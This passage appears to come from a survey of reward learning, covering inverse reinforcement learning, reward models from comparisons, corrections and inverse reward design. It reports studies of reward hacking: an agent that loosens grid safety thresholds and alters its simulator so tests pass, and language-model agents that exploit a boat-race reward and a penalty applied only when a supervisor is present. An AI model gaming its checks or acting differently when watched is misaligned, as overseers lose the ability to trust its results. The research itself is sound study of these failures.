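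Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, which adds a new set of free parameters at every step. They assume that the reward changes rarely, so they look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, and starts a new period when none can. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes. It would still fail for a person whose wants change often, because the explanation with the fewest changes would be wrong.

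### Demonstrations in several environments

Like these assumptions, new evidence from a different environment can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, an agent with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 waits 44% of the time under both reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.9, it waits 59% of the time under the true reward function and 39% under the shaped one, so enough demonstrations would distinguish the two.

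Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that can set the transition probabilities and watch the agent respond. They proved that the learner can recover the reward function as fully as theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments grows only logarithmically. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. In a follow-up with Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they used several tasks to learn a reward that generalises to new ones, whereas most earlier work had aimed to reproduce good behaviour in a single environment.

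Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if an agent follows the maximum entropy model, a learner can typically recover its reward function up to an added constant from its behaviour in two environments. The environments must share the reward function and differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The added constant doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends.

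The reason is that each environment leaves one free number per state, but both must produce the same reward for every action in every state. In the 49-position maze, that gives 245 equations for 98 unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner succeeds exactly when these equations leave only the added constant undetermined, which here requires 97 of them to be independent. They derived similar conditions for three environments, and for two that differ only in the discount factor.

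Two environments can fail this test if they are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Suppose two road networks share a discount factor and differ at a single junction. Comparing them cannot detect any potential whose expected value after each turn at that junction is the same in both networks, so most of the ambiguity remains. A small difference between environments is therefore enough to break the guarantee of transfer but may not identify the reward function.

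Passing the test may not be enough either when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. If the angles are small, the environments leave nearly the same changes undetected, and a small error in estimating the behaviour can become a large error after transfer.

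### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations are expensive, so the choice of environments matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing them. It suits cases where changing the environment is cheap compared with hiring a skilled demonstrator, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. The learner has a list of environments that share one reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features, and proceeds in two phases:

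1. It requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide further choices.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would provide the most information about the weights it knows least well, requests another demonstration and updates the estimate.

The information from an environment depends on how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed slightly. Shaping does not change the expert's behaviour, so it provides no information.

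Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of listed environments does not affect this rate, though a longer list lengthens the first phase. An environment that is not on the list may have an additional error from reward changes that none of the listed environments can reveal. Making the list more varied can reduce this error, but adding demonstrations cannot.

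In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start achieved with 20 demonstrations what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze reveals that no ordinary position is better than another. In another test, the learner had 100 demonstrations from ten environments that differed to varying degrees, and the researchers measured its worst loss across 1,000 new ones:

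| Method | Worst loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Two-phase method | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method (Buening and colleagues) | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 20.0 |
| IRL in one environment | 24.4 |

IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, which weakens the usual argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy. Ambiguity about the reward can evidently hurt performance more than learning a reward function helps it. Actively choosing among the ten environments had no advantage when they all revealed the same information.

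The two-phase method did slightly worse in experiments than the version that skips the first phase, although only the two-phase method has a proof. Villin and colleagues suggest that the first phase their theory prescribes is longer than the learner needs. Their experiments used small environments and simulated experts who followed the assumed human model exactly. If the expert departs from that model, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The method also requires the expert to want the same things in every environment, which is easier to ensure in simulation than with real people.

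## Learning from comparisons, corrections and other signals

Demonstrations take time and skill, but people also reveal their preferences in many other ways, such as saying which of two options is better, pushing a robot's arm aside, or switching a machine off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a learner can interpret all of these signals with a single formula.

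### One formula for many signals

Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice. The learner has to specify the set of options C that the person could have chosen from, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, so it can't directly score a shove or the press of a button. The person then chooses according to Boltzmann rationality:

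P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum covers every option c′ in C, and r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over reward functions, as it did for the commuter.

In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, and each path stands for itself. In a comparison, the options are the two paths offered. In a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position. With a stop command, the options are to stop the robot or do nothing. Stopping stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of its planned path.

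Suppose a household robot is about to cross a rug to deliver a drink. The delivery is worth 4 units to the owner, and a detour around the rug costs 2. The learner starts with even odds on whether the owner minds robots on the rug, in which case crossing it costs 8 units. A gentle push would cost 1 unit in delay and leave the robot crossing half the rug. With β at 0.5, the formula gives:

| What the owner does | Other options | Chance if the owner minds | Chance if not | Posterior that the owner minds |
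|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the detour | Cross the rug; stay put | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Prefers the detour in a comparison | Cross the rug | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Pushes the robot clear of the rug | No push; a gentle push | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Stops the robot | Do nothing | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The stop command is the strongest evidence here because the owner gives up the drink. Silence is also evidence, since the posterior falls to 0.12 if the owner watches and does nothing. The demonstration also suggests that the owner wants the drink, because staying put was one of its alternatives. The comparison and the push cannot show this, because all their options end with a delivery.

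If the signals are independent given the reward function, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. The choice of signal may also be informative, since an owner who presses a robot's stop button has chosen not to push the robot instead. But the learner usually has to guess which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that a wrong guess can make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wants.

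### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

When there are only two options and each stands for itself, the formula becomes:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two options, and dividing top and bottom by exp(βR₁) gives the second form. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is also the curve McFadden used for a choice between two routes. Because each option has a single score, two comparisons can determine a third. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the odds are 2.72 to 1 in each case. The odds for A over C must then be 2.72², or 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

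A reward model is a neural network that learns such scores from comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach, using people's comparisons of short segments of behaviour. For each comparison, the training loss is −log P(the option the person chose). With β at 1, the loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen option 2 units higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen option 2 units lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

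To apply this to a language model, developers show a person a prompt with two or more responses and ask which is best. They train a reward model on these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some later methods, such as Rafailov and colleagues', skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

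Only differences in score affect the predictions, and all the responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the data support ranking answers to one question but not comparing answers to different questions. People's choices may also differ from their own preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

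### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Ordinary training produces a single score for each response, without indicating its reliability. Developers often address this with an ensemble, training several networks separately and treating disagreement among them as uncertainty. This takes a lot of compute when each network is large. Dropout takes less because it uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction, but researchers disagree about how well the resulting spread of predictions approximates a posterior. Bayesian methods estimate a posterior over the network's weights, which is difficult when there are so many of them.

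*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation the Bayesian approach needs by restricting the network's weights to combinations of 200 adjustable numbers. The method keeps a Gaussian posterior over these numbers and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. The paper compares it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout and two other Bayesian approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task. Across all the tasks, the method predicted new comparisons at least as well as any alternative, and it trained about five times faster than the ensemble.

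Zhou and Biyik also tested calibration on one task, checking whether, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Their method had the lowest calibration error, though the ensemble did better on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Despite these gains in uncertainty estimation, policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward models they were trained on. Most of the labels came from a simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted those labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers. Their main experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as language models.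 Whatever the networks' size, if every network in an ensemble is trained using the Bradley-Terry model, they can all produce the same wrong reward when people compare options in some other way.

### Do people compare total reward or regret?

When people compare segments of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the one with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that they instead prefer the one with less regret, meaning the amount by which its actions fall short of the best available:

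regret = Σ (value of the best action − value of the action taken)

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a van is five steps from its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first segment has no regret. The second leaves the van seven steps away, so the best total reward it can still get is −9 instead of −5, a regret of 4. With β at 0.5, the regret model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first.

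Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, then asked them to compare pairs of segments. Across 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model predicted the answers better, but neither model was very accurate. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward model about 54%.

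With small samples of answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the total-reward model. Both models did well with large samples, but Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those data, its policies did worse than random ones.

The total-reward model has a theoretical weakness too. Changing the reward for every step from −1 to +1 does not change the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length, so comparing such segments cannot show which reward is correct. Yet the van should hurry to its destination if each step is worth −1, and never arrive if each step is worth +1. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies. But the regret model is harder to use, because the learner must work out the best actions under each candidate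 reward function. It also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare regret but the learner assumes they compare total reward. The learner then mistakes each action's advantage (its value minus the value of the best action) for its reward. The advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. On average, this is the true reward after potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. The mistake therefore preserves the ranking of policies in the original environment, as long as the learner gets the reward's additive constant right. However, the inferred reward can fail when the environment changes.

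Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer rather than the model. Showing people each segment's total reward or regret moved their answers towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to calculate either measure had the same effect within the same game. In a new game, only the training in total reward had a measurable effect, possibly because calculating regret was tiring. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, but each group had only nine people, and people tended towards regret even without prompting.

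The distinction currently matters little for most language models, because people usually compare single responses, which training treats as one step. It would matter more if people compared long sequences of actions.

### Corrections and their timing

A correction can also provide comparisons. The simplest approach treats it as a demonstration of ideal behaviour, but someone who grabs a robot's arm may only be doing the best they can from a bad position. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that the person prefers the corrected motion to what the robot had planned to do next. They also use the timing of the intervention. If the person waited before stepping in, the robot's behaviour had presumably been getting worse, so each moment leading up to the intervention should be better than the next.

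They tested these ideas on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The tests measured how well the learned values revealed the object's intended destination and how well they predicted the time until the person would intervene. In the runs used to select the models, the results were:

| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the destination | Error in predicting the intervention |
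|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, compared as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned motion, compared moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The destination error measures how far the inferred probabilities were from a target centred on the true destination. The way people corrected the robot was more useful for inferring where they wanted the object, while the timing of their interventions was more useful for predicting the next one. A model that combined the moment-by-moment comparisons with the steady decline did about as well on each task as the better of the two. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

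The training for the first task used the true destinations, so the low errors do not show that a robot could discover people's goals from corrections alone. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so their results do not show whether those values would reduce the need for further corrections.

### Preferences implicit in the state of a room

People leave evidence of their preferences even when they are not trying to communicate. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

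Their algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the room's current state s:

P(s | r) = Σ P(history | r), over all histories that end in s

The maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each history. In a simplified example, an indifferent Alice would break the vase on a third of her trips past it, and a careful Alice never would. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is intact is (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.02, if she is indifferent, and 1 if she is careful. With even prior odds, the posterior probability that she is careful is 0.98. But if she never walks near the vase, it survives either way, and the posterior stays at 0.50.

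Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot went around the vase, and in another room it left a moving toy train alone. A robot using a simpler method, which penalised any change to the room, broke the train at once to keep it in the same place. When the robot running the algorithm had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket, it started picking apples. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

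The robot broke a vase far from Alice's usual route. It avoided this vase when it did not know where she had started, because it considered routes on which she would have had to walk around it. The results also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been active. If she has had 100 time steps, an intact vase is stronger evidence that she is careful, but only two apples in a basket suggest that she hardly cares about apples.

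In the experiments, the robot had a complete model of how the room works and a hand-written list of relevant features, neither of which a real household robot would have. The method also cannot detect preferences satisfied without human effort. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

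## Inverse reward design: reading a written objective as evidence

A reward function that a designer writes by hand is also evidence of what the designer wants, but it can mislead outside the setting it was written for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly without driving on grass. Alice expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function covers only those. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through because the reward function has no penalty for doing so.

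Alice's reward function is a proxy reward, which may differ from what she wants. In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot infers the intended reward function from the proxy and the environment Alice had in mind when she wrote it. On maps without lava, a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's choice of one is no evidence against the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all".

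### From a proxy to a posterior

IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. Let w be the true reward weights, and let φ(p) be the average feature counts, such as steps taken and grass squares crossed, of a robot that follows proxy p in training. The human model is:

P(p | w) = exp(β × w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · φ(p′)), over every proxy p′ the designer could have written

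This is Boltzmann rationality applied to the choice of a reward function, with β measuring the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

The numbers Alice wrote affect the posterior only through the behaviour they produce in training. Suppose her training map has two routes to the target. One takes 6 steps on dirt, and the other takes 4 steps, 2 of them on grass. Each step lowers the reward by 1, and Alice's proxy subtracts a further 2 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. The learner considers true weights of 0 or −3 for grass and +5 or −5 for lava, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Let β be 1, and suppose half of the proxies Alice could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route.

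| Grass weight | Lava weight | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of a proxy that leads to the dirt route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| −3 | +5 | −6 | −10 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 0 | −5 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0 | +5 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The proxy is good evidence that Alice dislikes grass, because otherwise the grass route would have been better. It provides no evidence about lava, so the two lava weights remain equally likely.

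Z(w) stops the learner from favouring reward functions that rate everything highly. Adding 5 to the value of both routes would multiply both exp(w · φ(p)) and Z(w) by about 148, so their ratio would not change.

Z(w) is also what makes the posterior hard to compute. The learner has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, then calculate a new sum for each candidate w. A sampler such as PolicyWalk can ignore a constant that is the same for every candidate, but Z(w) differs between candidates and does not cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways:

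- They draw a limited number of random proxies, plan for each one and add up the results. Including the candidate w itself among the proxies improved the results.
- They replace the sum over proxies with a sum over all paths in the training environment, raised to the power β: Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · f(path)))^β, where f(path) counts the features along a path.

The second approximation turns IRD into maximum entropy IRL. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in training, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward function from these imagined demonstrations. It imagines more demonstrations when it believes the designer is more skilled. In the example, one imagined demonstration gives the same posterior as the exact formula. When β is 2, the probability that Alice dislikes grass is 0.982 under the exact formula and 0.985 under the approximation.

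### Crossing the lava

Suppose the robot now reaches a map where crossing one square of lava saves 3 steps, and each step saved is worth 1 unit. Crossing is worth 8 units more than going round if the lava weight is +5 (3 + 5 = 8), and 2 units less if it is −5 (3 − 5 = −2).

A planner that averages over the posterior assigns crossing the lava a value of +3, so it crosses. A robot that took the proxy literally and gave lava a weight of zero would do the same. The posterior therefore gives no protection here unless the planner accounts for the posterior's spread. A worst-case planner judges each option by the least favourable reward function, so it assigns crossing a value of −2 and goes round.

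*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward function inferred from demonstrations. In a small grid with one square of unknown reward, a planner that used the average reward valued the route through that square at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the value of the route through the square fell to 2.7, and the planner took the route around it.

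Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The calculation above set the value of going round to 0. If we set the value of crossing to 0 instead, going round is worth −8 under one reward function and +2 under the other. Its worst case is now −8, so the same planner with the same posterior crosses the lava. A planner that averages over the reward functions would make the same choice with either reference point.

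Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average feature counts from training.** The robot tends to reproduce the mix of features it would have encountered there.
- **The other paths available.** The robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate reward function.

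The training counts worked best in preliminary tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. "Inverse Reward Design" also compares choosing one worst-case reward function for the whole path with choosing a new one at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious and was substantially more robust. The paper suggests this is because the posterior was represented by a limited sample of reward functions. For the step-by-step version, each terrain needs at least one function in the sample that penalises it, while the whole-path version needs a single function that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

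### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a set of grid maps based on Alice's problem. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that identified lava but never appeared in training. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a machine earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one sensor's reading for lava matched grass and the other's matched the target. A robot that optimised the proxy literally could head for the lava, whereas one using IRD with worst-case planning favoured targets on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the robot touched lava less often with IRD than with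 literal optimisation.

In a harder version, the robot couldn't see the terrain types. It saw only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To turn these into a proxy, the experimenters either fitted a linear function to predict reward directly from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, or trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to its labels.

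With the linear function, IRD again avoided lava, even though no feature identified it. Many different sets of weights on the 50 numbers would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some of them implicitly penalised lava.

All the methods did worse with the classifier. It had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. IRD had a further problem because the training behaviour now depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The learner had to both find linear weights that reproduced this behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

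The experimenters generated the proxy reward functions themselves, so Lavaland tests the inference and the planning but not the assumption about how people write reward functions. A NIPS reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) asked for a more realistic test with a reward function obtained from a person.

### What IRD assumes

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the example, if the true lava weight is +5, Alice gets 8 units less when the robot goes round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the posterior.

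The prior also matters, particularly for features absent from training, because the proxy provides no evidence about them. If the prior gave a probability above 80% to lava being harmful, even the planner that averages would go round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also limited the candidate set to linear functions of the features. If the features had been each terrain's amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear function of them would have matched Alice's wishes.

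Finally, IRD assumes that the designer's errors are random, not biased in a consistent direction. If the training map contained a flower bed and Alice never noticed the robot driving over it, IRD would treat her proxy as evidence that she doesn't mind.

Some evidence suggests that designers choose a proxy by its results in training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their reward functions. Researchers from eight publications replied, and all eight had adjusted the function by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfying policy. They were therefore judging a particular algorithm's behaviour, which may have been far from optimal. A version of IRD that assumes a near-optimal robot could then make wrong inferences from their proxies.

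### A separate proxy for each environment

Designers usually want one reward function that works in several environments, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The learner treats each proxy as independent evidence about a single true reward function and multiplies the probabilities:

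P(w | p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w, environment 1) × … × P(pₙ | w, environment n)

User studies tested this with 30 people on a grid-world task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Working on one environment at a time took an average of 51.4% less time and reduced regret (the loss of true reward in new environments) by 69.8%.

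Part of this gain could have come from IRD's inference rather than from dividing up the task. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the inference to the single reward functions that people wrote for all the environments together. In the grid world this lowered regret, so IRD can help with reward functions written by people. Regret was still significantly lower when people worked on one environment at a time.

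In further grid-world experiments, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-off was easy with or without the method, and with all five, the designer had to consider all of them at once. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

In these studies, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to find weights that would produce it. A real designer also has to decide what good behaviour is. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so the studies do not show whether IRD protects against hazards that people forget.

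### Has IRD been scaled up?

IRD does not appear to have been scaled beyond small problems. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) applied IRD's human model to a simplified driving simulator with six reward features. Their system looks for environments where the current proxy may fail and shows them to the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot also seeks more information from the designer. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) extended IRD to cases where two sources imply conflicting reward functions. Their method falls back on a broader posterior instead of trusting either source completely, but they tested it only in a toy environment.

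The main obstacles are the number of planning problems the learner has to solve and the need for features that capture what matters.

Some newer methods also treat the proxy as useful but incomplete, without computing IRD's posterior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) starts from the proxy and uses comparisons between paths to learn a correction to it. A proxy that leads to very bad behaviour can need correcting for only a few transitions. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

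### Worst-case planning with correlated proxies

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case planning to larger problems by replacing the posterior with a simpler assumption. The method starts from a reference policy that is already acceptable and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations this policy encounters. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across all reward functions that have this correlation with the proxy.

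They rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, which therefore serves as the reference point. Let m be a policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. The policy's improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least:

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

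Suppose a policy has an average proxy reward of 2 and a χ² of 5. If r is 0.7, the guaranteed improvement is 1.4 − 0.71 = 0.69. If r is 0.4, it is 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12, so the policy could be worse than the reference. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. If a policy leaves those situations, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be, as with lava that Alice never saw.

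The set of possible reward functions can be so broad that the planner becomes too cautious. A second version of the method therefore considers only reward functions that are linear in known features. This restriction also shows the designer which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

Liu and colleagues tested their methods on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid world and RLHF. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward was based on commuting time. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. The new methods optimise worst-case reward, so that advantage is less surprising than their higher average rewards in the traffic and pandemic tasks, measured across 1,000 randomly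 chosen reward functions at each level of correlation.

Some of the improvement came from measuring departures from the reference policy more accurately. ORPO also became more robust when Liu and colleagues trained its estimator for longer. The linear version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from its list. There is also no established way to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. If the true correlation differs from the chosen r, the guarantee may not hold.

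### How much a fixed objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must provide to make a fixed reward function safe for a very capable agent. They consider reward functions that score outcomes, not the actions that produce them. In one example, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can rule out any one failure like this after noticing it, but there may be too many to list in advance.

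Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting without knowing what the designer wants. An agent that also knows nothing about the world is mostly harmless. A robot that moves at random, for instance, falls over and stays there. A highly capable agent that optimises an unrelated reward function may rearrange the world in pursuit of it, which is likely to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, and prove that avoiding this requires:

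bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

The attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins. The first lands heads with probability equal to the threshold. The second lands heads with probability equal to the expected reward from optimising an unrelated function, plus half a standard deviation.

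If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is no larger than a small photograph file, so the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective is impractical.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much higher figure for a coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to list millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one is probably unattainable. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If 1% of outcomes are safe, about 7 bits is enough to identify one. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any particular outcome is extraordinarily hard to attain.

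The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but the requirement can stay just as high if reaching a group is no easier than reaching one of its members. IRD assumes much more generalisation, because its linear weights apply to every path. Even with its caution, IRD would face the same bound if the theorem's assumptions held, because choosing the worst case at each step produces another fixed reward function.

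Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can improve on acting in ignorance, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough. They suggest either limiting an agent's capabilities or updating its objective as it acts. An earlier, related result in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. The dissertation also proposes continually updating the incentives as one remedy.

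### Language models in safety gridworlds

Small experiments with language models show what can happen when training treats a proxy as the whole objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of grid-world safety tests into text. In some of the tests, the agent is trained on an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wants.

Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on tests where the observed reward differs from a hidden score. In one test, a shortcut crosses a square that the observed reward penalises only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always applies the penalty. In another, a boat should complete laps of a track, but it can collect reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward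 and the hidden score. After training on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had observed rewards of about 22 and hidden scores near 0, whereas completing laps would have scored about 50. On the supervisor test, the largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score, though its training had not finished.

The models found the exploit early and stopped looking for alternatives. Giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past actions and rewarding more varied output all failed to fix this.

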